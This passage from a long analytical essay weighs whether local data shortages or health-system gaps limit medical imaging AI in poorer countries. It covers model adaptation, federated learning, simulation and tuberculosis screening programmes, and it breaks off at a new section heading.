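NHSX, the English agency that began and sponsored the study in 2020, became part of another body in 2022, two years before the results appeared in print. A platform that belongs to a single office can lose its main supporter in a reorganisation even if nobody has decided to end the platform.

Rana and colleagues suggest paying for upkeep from several sources: World Bank loans for digital health, charitable grants and a small levy on medical tests that use AI. They acknowledge that nobody has yet published figures for the financial return on maintaining such data. The levy is the most interesting idea, because it would keep bringing in money after a grant ends. At five cents a test, 500,000 tests a year would cover the $25,000 that the district hospital budgeted for a data manager and storage. A country where doctors already use AI widely could raise that easily, but one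 still waiting for a model that works on its patients would raise almost nothing and would need somebody else to pay for its first dataset.

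## Ways to need less local data, or to leave it where it is

A hospital that cannot pay for a large dataset may not need one. It can start from a model already trained on other people's scans, train a model jointly with other hospitals, or add artificial images to its own scans. These methods can reduce the number of local scans needed for training, sometimes to a few dozen, but they do much less to reduce the number needed for testing.

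### Adapting a large model with a few local scans

A foundation model has already learned a lot about scans, so a hospital only has to adapt it to one local task. In the version that takes the least computing, staff freeze the model's encoder (leave it unchanged), as the Mayo team did, and train a small classifier on the numbers it produces from labelled local scans. They then test the classifier on patients they set aside at the start. Fine-tuning also adjusts some or all of the encoder, which takes more computing and can spoil what the encoder had learned if there are few local scans.

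*Wrong Organ, Right Physics* (Geldenhuys, Jansen van Vüren and colleagues, 2026) used frozen encoders to detect tuberculosis on lung ultrasound. The data came from a referral hospital in Benin, where clinicians had scanned 504 patients at 14 points on the chest with a portable probe connected to a smartphone. The study compared 17 encoders by training the same kind of classifier on top of each. Some encoders had learned from everyday photographs, some from ordinary video and some from ultrasound videos of the heart.

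The choice of encoder made little difference. In the development data, the best and worst encoders' average AUROCs differed by 2.5 percentage points, less than the 2.7 points that could be detected with so few patients. Pretraining on heart ultrasound was no better than pretraining on ordinary video. A much simpler step, putting each encoder's outputs on a common scale before classification, improved the results of all 17 encoders, by 1.2 points on average.

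On 101 held-out patients, the best encoder's AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.888 for an earlier system. At a threshold that caught 90% of cases, specificity rose from 60% to as much as 79%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 79% figure ran from 27% to 92%, so nobody yet knows whether the model meets the World Health Organization's minimum specificity of 60% for this kind of screening test. Geldenhuys and colleagues conclude that their study was limited by the number of labelled patients, not the encoder.

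Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, measured how much a few local examples help. They trained a model, SonoBase, on ultrasound images from dozens of public datasets, then used it to measure the circumference of the fetal abdomen in scans from Sierra Leone and Tanzania. Health workers with one hour of training had made these scans by sweeping a handheld probe across the mother's belly. For comparison, the team trained specialised models on the local scans alone.

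| Model | Local labelled examples | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| SonoBase | None | 18.9 mm |
| SonoBase | 5 | 17.2 mm |
| SonoBase | 30 | 13.7 mm |
| Best specialised model | 300 | 10.8 mm |

Training on thirty examples closed almost two thirds of the gap between the unadapted SonoBase and the best specialised model. The test helped SonoBase by supplying a rough box around the abdomen, which a health worker would otherwise have to draw. Training on a small local set can also make a model worse. Before adaptation, another foundation model's error was 14.8 mm, smaller than SonoBase's, but the same training on five examples doubled it to 29.8 mm.

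For chest X-rays, *Few-Shot Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Tuberculosis Detection Using DenseNet* (2026) moved a tuberculosis model from one dataset to another and found that the gains flattened after about 50 labelled images per class. It describes the curve as

performance ≈ a(1 − e^(−bk))

where k is the number of local images per class, a is the ceiling and b sets how quickly the model approaches it. Taken literally, the formula gives a performance of zero without any local images, so it makes more sense as a description of the gain from adaptation. If the first ten images per class brought half of the possible gain, 50 would bring 97% of it.

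If a model already recognises a disease, a few dozen local images may be enough to adapt it to a new machine or clinic. Teaching it an unfamiliar disease would take more. Even modest collections are slow to build. *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025) describes a Ugandan team that spent over a year collecting about 2,000 chest X-rays to adapt a general model to tuberculosis.

### Asking a general-purpose model to read the scan

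Skipping the training would be cheaper still. A user can give a scan to a general-purpose model, the kind that also writes text and code, and ask what the scan shows. If the answers were reliable, a clinic without data staff could use such a model right away.

So far these models have read reports much better than scans. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), a November test of models that anyone can download, measured AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for detecting findings in written radiology reports and 0.62 to 0.73 for detecting them on CT scans. The models are therefore useful for labelling an archive that has reports, but many X-rays in poor hospitals never get a report.

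*ABRA* (2026) found a similar gap in commercial models that operated radiology software on their own. When the test supplied the findings and the models only had to record them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When they had to find the lesions themselves, they scored 0.03 and 0.02. The best model at this task, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. Newer versions have come out since the test in May 2026, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

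The gap is narrower for chest X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the majority answer of three human readers was right on 76% of 80 questions. The best of three downloadable models, Gemma 4, was right on 69% of those it answered, but another scored only 5%. The individual human readers ranged from 59% to 81%.

Medical training doesn't reliably make a general model better. In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, Takeda and Sakai (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of medical and non-medical models. They found no significant advantage for the medical models across eight kinds of image, though the non-medical ones were especially prone to classifying images by the words printed on them. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), general commercial models diagnosed brain scans better than medically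 trained ones. For mammograms, however, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) concludes that GPT-5 was no substitute for software built for the task.

A model that needs no local training data may still need local data to set its threshold. MedGemma, a medically trained model in the November test, was the best of five at ranking brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them, with an AUROC of 0.82. Yet it described 93% of the scans as severely blurred. Its ranking would be useful only after someone had checked it against labelled scans and chosen a threshold. These tests compared models rather than countries, so they don't show how well any of the models would read an X-ray from a district hospital in Malawi.

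### Federated learning

Hospitals that may not share images can sometimes share what a model learns from them. In federated learning, a central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own images and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's internal numbers. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and begins another round. In the standard method, each hospital's update counts in proportion to its number of images. With two hospitals,

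w_new = w_old + (n₁/N) × Δ₁ + (n₂/N) × Δ₂

where w is one of the model's internal numbers, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from the two hospitals, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of images, and N is the total.

Suppose a city hospital has 900 X-rays, a district hospital has 100, and w starts at 0.50. Training raises w to 0.60 at the city hospital and lowers it to 0.20 at the district hospital. The server weights each change by the hospital's share of the X-rays, so the new value is 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.56. The server does the same for millions of other numbers.

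The district hospital's images lowered w three times as strongly as the city's raised it, but w still rose, so the shared model may suit the district's patients badly if they really are different. Weighting the two hospitals equally would have given 0.40, but the district's 100 images would then count as much as the city's 900, even though chance affects a small sample more. Some newer methods let each hospital keep a version of the model that fits its own patients. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) tried one on blood tests from 25 centres of very different sizes. Twenty-four centres got better results than they had alone, and those with the weakest models of their own tended to gain most.

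#### A trial in eight African countries

Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, tried federated learning on chest X-rays for tuberculosis with research centres in eight African countries. Nigeria had 1,726 images, Uganda 507 and Senegal only 98. If the server weighted each country by its number of images, Nigeria would have 51% of the influence and Senegal 3%. Ghana and The Gambia had no local images to offer, so the team gave each 250 from a public collection that researchers in Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia helped assemble. The trial therefore tested the network connections in eight countries but used local images from only six.

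Most centres could not train a useful model alone. Some had so many tuberculosis cases that their models labelled everyone as sick, while other centres' models labelled everyone as healthy. Nigeria's model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% on local images, but only 67% and 26% on images from Mozambique, which is worse than guessing. Fabila and colleagues report that the federated model outperformed the local ones on sensitivity, specificity and their average, balanced accuracy.

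This is encouraging, but the test sets were tiny. The team kept a tenth of each centre's images for testing, which in Senegal means about ten X-rays. They also didn't train a model on all the images pooled together, so the trial doesn't show how much accuracy the hospitals gave up by keeping their images on site.

*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles in which pooling the data did better than federated learning in 78% of comparisons on measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on measures of ranking, such as AUROC. Where both approaches were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points. Federated learning was more accurate than training at a single hospital in 83% of cases. Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue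 that the comparison with single-hospital training matters more, because hospitals often have no lawful way to pool their images.

#### Computers and connections

Federated learning can run on modest computers. In *Democratizing AI in Africa*, Fabila, Campello and colleagues (2024) trained a model on fetal ultrasound images from Spain and from the five African countries where Sendra-Balcells and colleagues had gathered them. They used ordinary computers in Algeria, Ghana and Uganda, two computers with graphics processors in Spain, and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The federated model was nearly as accurate as one trained on all the images together.

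The whole group had to wait for its slowest member, the Raspberry Pi, which took 27 minutes per round even after the team cut its passes through its images from ten to three. Over 20 rounds that adds up to about nine hours, which is tolerable for a small model and a few hundred images but would not be for 3D scans. The Raspberry Pi was also in Spain, so the experiment tested a cheap computer, but not on an African power supply.

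Model updates are also smaller than image archives. ResNet-50, the network in both studies, has about 25 million internal numbers, which take up roughly 100 megabytes. Sending and receiving it 20 times on the two-megabit connection from the earlier example would take about four and a half hours, compared with almost five days to upload 7,000 X-rays.

A slow connection is less of a problem than one that drops. In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) tested Flower, a popular federated learning program, with artificial network faults. Training failed only when messages took more than five seconds to arrive or more than half of the data packets were lost. They give typical figures for rural Africa of 0.5 to 3 seconds' delay and 10% to 30% packet loss, well within those limits. But their model was tiny, and they did not test what happens when a hospital loses power. In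 the eight-country trial, which also used Flower, connections failed often. Flower could not always resume after a break, and hospital IT staff rarely had the skills to repair the set-up.

Richer hospitals have connection problems too. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a joint project between Utrecht and Heidelberg in which firewalls blocked any direct link, so the two sites exchanged updates through a cloud storage folder.

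#### What an update can reveal

Even if images never leave a hospital, the changes they make to a model during training can reveal information about them. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight and add up the results. If a hospital trains it on one image, each weight changes in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. Pixels of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 might produce changes of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.05. Anyone who sees these changes can reconstruct the picture, apart from its overall brightness.

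Reconstructing images from an update is harder in real networks, because they have many layers and the update averages over many images. It is easiest when a hospital has few images. One defence is differential privacy, in which the hospital limits how much any one patient can affect the update and adds random noise. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) applies it to chest X-rays. The noise also makes updates less useful, especially those from small hospitals, because the same amount of noise obscures an update from 98 patients more than one from 1,700.

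AFRICAI-RI, a larger EU-funded project now under way, aims to build the first federated imaging network in sub-Saharan Africa and to develop tools for tuberculosis and pneumonia, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It runs from 2025 to 2029, and one of its two leaders, Karim Lekadir, also worked on both of the earlier African studies, according to IDRC Uganda. Federated learning removes the need to move data, which helps with archives that hospitals cannot share, but the project's hospitals will still need to take, store and label their own images.

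### Generated images

When a hospital has some examples of a disease but too few, software can generate more. A diffusion model, a common type of generator, learns by removing noise that its developers have added to real scans. It can then start from pure noise and refine it step by step into a plausible new scan. A label such as "pneumothorax" steers the model towards one kind of image.

Developers use generators mainly to rebalance a dataset. Suppose a hospital has 950 healthy X-rays from two machines and 50 tuberculosis X-rays, almost all from the older machine. A classifier could learn to predict tuberculosis from signs that the older machine took the image. A generator that has learned how images from both machines look could produce tuberculosis images in the style of the newer one, which would make this shortcut useless. Adding generated images to the training data of the multiple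 sclerosis model described earlier raised its AUROC at new sites by almost 0.10, which suggests that the gain can be large.

However, the generator can only recombine what it has learned. If every liver tumour in its training data grew in a scarred liver, a request for more tumours will produce more tumours in scarred livers. It may well be able to draw a tumour in a healthy liver if asked, but its training data include no examples of such tumours in young patients with hepatitis B, so the result would be a guess that looks convincing. The missing information is in patients whom nobody has scanned, or whose scans the developers don't have. A generator trained on a much larger foreign collection can supply missing patterns, but only if that collection includes them.

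Generated images are particularly misleading in a test set. If a team turned ten real patients into 1,000 images and a model found 90% of them, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the images come from only ten independent patients, so the margin is closer to 19 points. A hospital that uses a generator therefore still needs real examples of every pattern that matters, and a test set of only real patients.

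### Simulating the scanner

Simulation can replace patients' scans more completely when the task depends on the machine rather than the disease. The best example so far comes from MRI reconstruction, in which a computer turns a scanner's measurements into an image. The scanner's receiver coils measure how much of the signal consists of broad patterns and how much of fine ones. Taking all of these measurements is slow. Skipping some shortens the scan, but the image then contains faint, overlapping copies of itself unless software corrects them.

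Physicists know exactly how the measurements arise:

k = MF(Sm) + ε

Here m is the object in the scanner, S is the sensitivity of a coil at each point, and F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its broad and fine patterns. M marks which measurements the scanner takes, ε is noise, and k is what the coil records.

In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (November 2026), Shang, Zhan and colleagues used this equation to make training data from ordinary photographs. They treated each photograph as the object in the scanner, simulated a random set of coils, added noise and deleted some of the measurements. This gave them incomplete measurements paired with the correct picture. They made 1.1 million of these pairs and trained a network to reconstruct the picture from the measurements.

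They also trained the same network on real brain scans from New York University, all from one manufacturer's machines. Larger versions trained on these scans did worse on unfamiliar scanners because they had adapted too closely to the training data, while larger versions trained on the simulated samples kept improving. The real dataset had about 71,000 images, so part of the difference could come from quantity, but the team found that real scans were too alike to support a large network even when the two datasets were similar in size.

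For the main comparison, the team combined about a million simulated samples with the real ones. The model trained on this mix beat the next best method by 1.06 to 3.95 decibels on eight sets of unfamiliar scans, or roughly 22% to 60% less squared error. A version trained only on simulated samples did slightly worse but still beat every other method. The unfamiliar machines included a weak 0.3-tesla scanner, which is relevant because many African hospitals have low-field models.

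Two radiologists then rated scans of 50 people in Shenzhen, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, without knowing which method had produced each image. When the scanner kept slightly under a third of the measurements, they judged every image from the new method good enough for diagnosis, but none from the leading network trained on real scans.

This works because the same equation gives the right answer for any object, whether a photograph of a street or a brain, so the network learns to undo the scanner's effects without learning anatomy. Diagnosis has no such equation, because physics can predict the X-ray a given lung would produce but not what tuberculosis does to lungs across thousands of patients of different ages, with and without HIV. A developer could paste simulated lesions into real scans, but would first have to learn their shapes, sizes and positions from patients. Simulation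 can therefore help with diagnosis to the extent that someone has already measured how the disease varies.

Even for reconstruction, the method's training must include the same pattern of skipped measurements that the scanner will use, and performance dropped sharply when it didn't. Shang and colleagues also deleted measurements from completed scans instead of running a scanner faster, so hospitals don't yet know how the method performs in practice. To check, a hospital would need complete raw measurements from its own machine, which archives rarely keep. If the method works in practice, it could increase the supply of data as well as reduce the need for it, because faster scans would let a country with few MRI scanners examine more patients with each one.

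### Testing a model where the images are

Remote testing lets a developer find out how a model performs at a hospital without receiving any images. The hospital prepares a labelled test set, and the developer sends the model. The hospital's computer runs the model on the test set, compares its outputs with the labels, and returns only the scores, not the model updates that federated training would require.

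Garcia-Dias and colleagues built a platform, FLIP, that does this, and ran it between sites in London and Thailand. Each site decides separately whether to approve each project, and staff can see beforehand whether a job will train a model or only test one. The platform can score several models on the same images, so a hospital could compare an imported model with a version it has adapted. The trial used artificial chest X-rays, so it shows that the system works under both countries' security rules, but not how well a model performs on Thai patients.

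Because the developer never sees the images, simple mistakes can go unnoticed. A fault in FLIP's software once fed X-rays to a model sideways, which lowered every score without producing an error message. A developer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model was unsuitable for the hospital. Someone on site has to look at a few images as the model receives them. The hospital should also ask for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use, because an AUROC alone would not have shown that a model like MedGemma gives nearly everyone the same answer.

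### Cheap training, expensive testing

If 50 images per class are enough to adapt a foundation model to one disease, the training images cost $1,250. At the same price per image, 30,000 local X-rays cost $375,000. The test set still costs $42,000 from the hospital's archive or $266,000 from a survey of villages. Remote testing saves the expense of moving the images, but somebody still has to find the patients and establish who is ill.

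The test set in the Benin study was too small to estimate specificity precisely, a problem that no choice of encoder can fix. The estimate was based on 58 people without tuberculosis. Estimating a specificity of 79% to within five percentage points would take about 255, even if the threshold were already fixed.

For MRI reconstruction, these results contradict the supply-side view, because photographs and a good simulation worked better than real scans from one hospital system. For diagnosis, a hospital now needs far fewer training images than supporters of that view might assume, provided that others have released theirs. SonoBase exists because researchers in 17 countries made their ultrasound images public, and each new adaptation method makes such releases more useful to hospitals elsewhere. A donor with $50,000 for one district hospital should therefore probably download the model and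 spend most of the money on a test set that the hospital's doctors trust.

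## Limits that more data does not remove

The donor could also spend the $50,000 on batteries for the X-ray machine, or on a clerk who telephones patients whose scans look abnormal. Supporters of the health-system view, the main rival to the supply-side view, argue that this would often do more good. They say imaging AI in poor countries depends mostly on whether clinics have power, network connections and working scanners, whether staff act on the results, whether patients get treatment, and whether anyone can pay for and regulate the tools. Nievelstein and colleagues list seven barriers to using AI on children's scans, and only one is data. For example, unclear rules on storing health data in the cloud can block many products, while software on a hospital's own computers needs technical support the hospital may not have. The list comes from their own experience and a targeted literature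 search, so it doesn't show which barrier matters most.

### Eye screening in Thailand and Rwanda

The best-known example comes from *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020), a study of 11 Thai clinics where nurses used Google's software to check photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, so nurses elsewhere often took photographs with the lights on. A patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean missing a day's work. Slow connections also delayed screening, and at one clinic a two-hour internet failure cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

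Google might have reduced the rejections by training the software on photographs from dim clinics. A lack of representative data therefore explains part of the problem, but not the internet failure.

The software did well when the photograph was usable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same photographs, and both had a specificity of about 95%. In 2024, Google announced that partners in Thailand and India would aim for six million free screenings over ten years. Neither the accuracy figures nor the screening target shows how many patients get treatment in time to keep their sight.

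In a trial in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 275 people whom software had flagged for diabetic eye disease. One group heard the result immediately, and the other waited three to five days for a human reader's assessment. Within 30 days, 51.5% of the first group had gone to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of the second. The software helped by giving results sooner rather than by being more accurate. Even so, almost half of the patients who got an immediate result did not go to the clinic.

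### Tuberculosis software and its targets

Tuberculosis screening is a better test of the two views, because data is less scarce there. Developers have trained the software partly on X-rays from LMICs, and one leading product, qXR, comes from a company in Mumbai. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026) reports that the head of the Global Fund, a large international health donor, said in March 2026 that AI-assisted screening was running in more than 22 countries where the Fund supports tuberculosis programmes. People whose X-rays score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a molecular test, usually Xpert.

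The World Health Organization (WHO) advises that software may replace human readers in screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis (TB). The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, partly because WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* found no sound way to pool results across products. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a newer guideline. In June 2025, WHO approved six products after independent tests, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO does not yet recommend any product for younger children, and it requires a confirmatory test before treatment.

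WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets minimum accuracy targets for three kinds of screening test. The table compares these targets with results from three sources. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology* (2025) covers CAD4TB in South Africa and Lesotho. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) analyses qXR scores from 52,835 people in Uganda. The last row comes from *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials*, which combines a systematic review's estimate of sensitivity, in people with and without symptoms, with a specificity from another source.

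| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a single screening test | 90% | 80% |
| Target for a test used with a second screening test | 90% | 60% |
| Target for a cheap test in hard-to-reach places | 60% | 98% |
| CAD4TB version 7, South Africa and Lesotho | 90% | 65% |
| qXR in Uganda, manufacturer's threshold | 79% | 95% |
| qXR in Uganda, lower threshold | 90% | 84% |
| Systematic review | 62% | About 89% |

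With the lower threshold, qXR's estimated sensitivity of 90% just about meets the first target. But the Ugandan programme took sputum only from people who scored above that threshold, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of the others were ill. They assumed one in 1,000. At three in 1,000, the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity would be only 75%. The systematic review's estimate of 62% is a reason to take the 75% seriously.

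### Thresholds that depend on machines and laboratories

The same score from computer-aided detection software can mean different things on different X-ray machines. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Lesotho and South Africa that had to reset its thresholds soon after it began. The team used data from a national survey in Lesotho to set the threshold at the South African site, where the X-ray machine was similar to the survey's. For Lesotho, they used another group's data from a matching machine. To be representative for setting thresholds, a dataset had to come from similar equipment, even if it came from the neighbouring country.

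The appropriate threshold also depends on the software version, as the CAD4TB study found, and on the patient. In Uganda, a man under 40 with a qXR score of 0.47 had about a 2% chance of a positive sputum test. A woman of 40 or over had the same chance at a score of 0.89. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without more false alarms, a small gain that requires almost no extra resources.

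Laboratory capacity can matter more than any of this. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a Médecins Sans Frontières programme in Manila that started with a CAD4TB threshold of 25, chosen to refer 35% of people for sputum tests, the share its radiologists had referred. Referrals rose to 37.5%, so staff raised the threshold to 28, and later to 32. That brought referrals below 25%, while the share of people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Some of that drop may be due to chance or a change in who came for screening. Staff there told interviewers that the software let them screen more people, but Carnimeo concludes in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that lasting use depends on technical support and on involving health workers and residents.

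A tuberculosis screening programme that can't test enough people misses patients its software can already find. In Uganda, lowering the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the share of people who need a sputum test from about 5% to 17%. More than 1% of the extra people would test positive, so at $20 a test, each additional case would cost less than $2,000 in testing, which is cheap by the standards of tuberculosis screening. A programme that misses these patients for lack of tests would gain little from a better model.

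### Who gets found, and who gets treated

The trial in Lesotho and South Africa followed people from their homes to treatment. Of 32,083 adults in the chosen households, 36% were never screened, almost all because they were out when the team came. Nobody who was present and eligible refused. If the unscreened adults had tuberculosis as often as the screened adults, 36 of every 100 adults with the disease never had an X-ray. Software that catches 90% of cases would miss about six of the other 64.

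The true loss was probably larger, because men made up 53% of the absent adults but 38% of the participants, and in the Ugandan programme men were about four times as likely as women to test positive. Weekend visits might have reached more of the absent men, but adding training data would not have.

Of 78 people diagnosed at screening, 70 (90%) were on treatment about eight weeks later, though a research team that visits and telephones its patients probably does better than an ordinary clinic. Screening cost $20 per person and $5,454 per case found. Giving everyone a sputum test would have found more cases but cost an estimated $6,961 for each, so the software was worth having. The trial mainly tested whether a blood test for people with middling scores would save money by avoiding some sputum tests, and found that it did not. The software alone found 69 of 73 cases, while the version with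 the blood test found 60 and cost 37% more per case.

Larger programmes lose patients at different points. A programme in Delhi's slums X-rayed 168,568 people in nine months, less than a tenth of an estimated population of 1.83 million, which included children too young to take part. But 92% of the people flagged by software from qXR's maker had a molecular test, and 877 had tuberculosis, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam* covers 1.4 million people X-rayed at health facilities. About 85% of those with suspicious X-rays had a molecular test, and 91% of the patients diagnosed began treatment.

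Losses after diagnosis can be much higher in routine care. *Gaps in HIV testing among people with presumptive TB in Mozambique* reports that 15% of diagnosed patients did not start treatment, largely because they could not get results the same day. Health workers there screened for symptoms instead of using X-rays. *Lessons from a systematic tracing process* reports that between 21% and 64% of people diagnosed in South African hospitals never enter the treatment register.

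Starting treatment isn't enough either. *Treatment outcomes of individuals with tuberculosis* (Zaidi, Horton and Esmail, 2026) followed 7,381 patients treated after mobile X-ray screening of about a million people in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. Only 75% completed treatment successfully, compared with a national average of 92%. More than half had no laboratory confirmation of tuberculosis, and these patients were more likely to stop coming for treatment. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that people who felt well saw less reason to continue. If so, better screening makes this problem worse, because it finds people earlier. Many patients had also been unable to cough up enough sputum for a test. WHO now allows a tongue swab in such cases (*Tuberculosis*), which may help more than a better reading of the X-ray.

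The cost of finding a case also depends on whom a programme screens. The Lesotho and South Africa trial found one case for every 263 people, while *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB* reports one for every 37 to 39 in Nigeria. At $20 per person, finding one case among 38 people would cost about $760. The Nigerian programme would have spent more on sputum tests, but hardly enough to close a sevenfold gap.

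### When better accuracy helps less than better follow-up

An invented district shows how these losses combine. It has 1,000 people with tuberculosis. The programme X-rays half of them, and the software flags 80% of those. Of the people flagged, 60% come back for a sputum test, which is always right. Of those diagnosed, 90% are treated successfully. The number treated is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 216

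The table shows what happens if the programme improves one step by ten percentage points and leaves the rest alone.

| Improvement | People treated | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| X-rayed: 50% to 60% | 259 | 43 |
| Flagged: 80% to 90% | 243 | 27 |
| Came back for a test: 60% to 70% | 252 | 36 |
| Treated: 90% to 100% | 240 | 24 |

Adding d points to a step that now works for p% of people multiplies the total by 1 + d/p, so the same ten points help most where the programme is weakest. Better software does less than better follow-up whenever

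Δs/s < Δr/r

where s is the software's sensitivity, r is the share of flagged people who come back, and Δ marks the improvement in each. Here, ten more points of sensitivity are worth 12.5%, and the programme could get the same gain by raising the share who come back from 60% to 67.5%. The answer changes if 92% already come back, as in Delhi. Even perfect follow-up would then add less than 9%, and the software would be the better thing to improve.

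Costs can also reverse the answer. Suppose a clerk who telephones patients and pays their bus fares costs the district $10,000 a year and achieves the ten-point rise in follow-up. That is about $280 for each extra person treated. If the ten points of sensitivity require $100,000 of new training data, a single district would spend $3,700 per extra person in the first year. But every district can use the improved model, whereas each needs its own clerk. Once 14 similar districts use the model, it costs less per extra person than the clerks. Buying data could therefore be the better choice for a health minister but not for the head of one district hospital.

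*Importance of confirmatory test characteristics in optimizing community-based screening for tuberculosis* (Brümmer, Ryckman and colleagues, 2025) presents a more realistic model of a $1 million screening campaign for 500,000 adults in Uganda, about 8,000 of whom have tuberculosis. The budget is enough to screen only 30% of the adults. After further losses, 1,151 patients start treatment, and the campaign prevents 135 of 1,136 expected deaths. The X-ray step has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. On the model's average figures, software that made no mistakes would raise the number treated by about 27%, because it would find the 10% of cases that the X-ray step misses and save enough on needless tests to screen more people. That is roughly the gain from adding $270,000 to the budget. Better accuracy would therefore help, but it can't make up for the 70% of adults who are never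 screened.

Brümmer and colleagues used the model to compare improvements to the sputum test. Raising its sensitivity from 69% to 80% increased the number of patients treated the most. Halving its price prevented more deaths, because the money saved would be used to reach more people with high levels of bacteria, who are the most likely to die. Choosing an investment only by the number of patients treated can therefore miss the one that prevents more deaths.

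### Data as the way to find out what works

A supporter of the supply-side view can reply that nobody can do these calculations without local data. In Uganda, the software's sensitivity is either about 90% or about 75%, depending on how many people with low scores are ill. A ministry choosing between software and clerks needs to know which. Finding out would require sputum tests from perhaps 10,000 people with low scores, at $20 each, or $200,000 in total. About ten of them would test positive if the sensitivity is 90%, and about 30 if it is 75%.

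Missing data can also keep a tool out of use. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, attribute the lack of a WHO recommendation for children to insufficient evidence on accuracy and clinical benefit. Even a clinic with reliable power and a full staff would have no WHO-recommended software for a ten-year-old. WHO also tested products on independent data before recommending them, and governments and donors are unlikely to pay for a tool based only on the manufacturer's claims. However, WHO (2025) names the shortage of cheap, accurate screening tests as the main obstacle to wider screening, which doesn't fit neatly with either view.

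This reply is convincing about test data but gives little support for larger training sets. A manufacturer's update can also make a product worse, as Soreta and colleagues note, so hospitals have to repeat the tests. Proof that a tool works doesn't guarantee funding for it, as Obermeyer's complaint about American insurers suggests. Screening programmes also produce much of the data that supply-side advocates want. Delhi's programme now has 168,568 X-rays, 16,866 of them with a molecular test result, but almost none of those results would come from people the software cleared.

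A trial could test the two views by varying both data and follow-up. Researchers would randomly assign districts to standard software or a version adapted and calibrated with local data, and separately to ordinary follow-up or extra help with reaching and keeping patients. They would measure how many people completed treatment and how much each improvement cost. If the local data led to more completed treatments per dollar, the moderate form of the supply-side view would have its first direct support from patients' outcomes. If the local data raised accuracy but hardly changed the number of people who completed treatment, the health-system view would be right, at least for those districts.

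The trials so far have not tested whether retraining a model on local data would help as much as taking screening to where people are. The one in Lesotho and South Africa used the same software for everyone, as does CHASE-TB, the Ugandan trial that supplied Sung and colleagues' data. According to *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB*, CHASE-TB compares vans in busy public places with vans beside a health facility, and its main outcome is the number of people who start treatment in each area. It was still under way when *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* appeared in September 2026. Its results should show how much a programme gains by going to where people are, but comparing that with the gain from local data would have required a third group of areas with a locally retrained model.

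## How data extraction happens and whom it harms

A company anywhere in the world could copy the X-rays from Delhi's screening programme and use them to improve its product. Copying alone would not deprive anyone in Delhi of anything, but whether the company treated the patients fairly would depend on the terms.

Data extraction means taking data from a population on terms that give it little control over how the data are used and little share in their value. Much cross-border sharing is not extraction by this definition. VinBigData, for example, put its Vietnamese X-rays on an American server but set the conditions of use and kept the originals. Extraction can also happen within one country, as it would if a private hospital in Lagos sold its patients' scans to a Nigerian company without telling them.

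Rana and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define data sovereignty as authority held by the institutions closest to the patients. They count neither a law that keeps data on local servers nor permission to use the data as sovereignty. Their definition has a gap, because a hospital can have full authority over its scans while its patients have none. It therefore helps to ask whether the hospital and its patients could each refuse a deal, and what the other side has to give them in return.

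### From a district hospital to a product sold abroad

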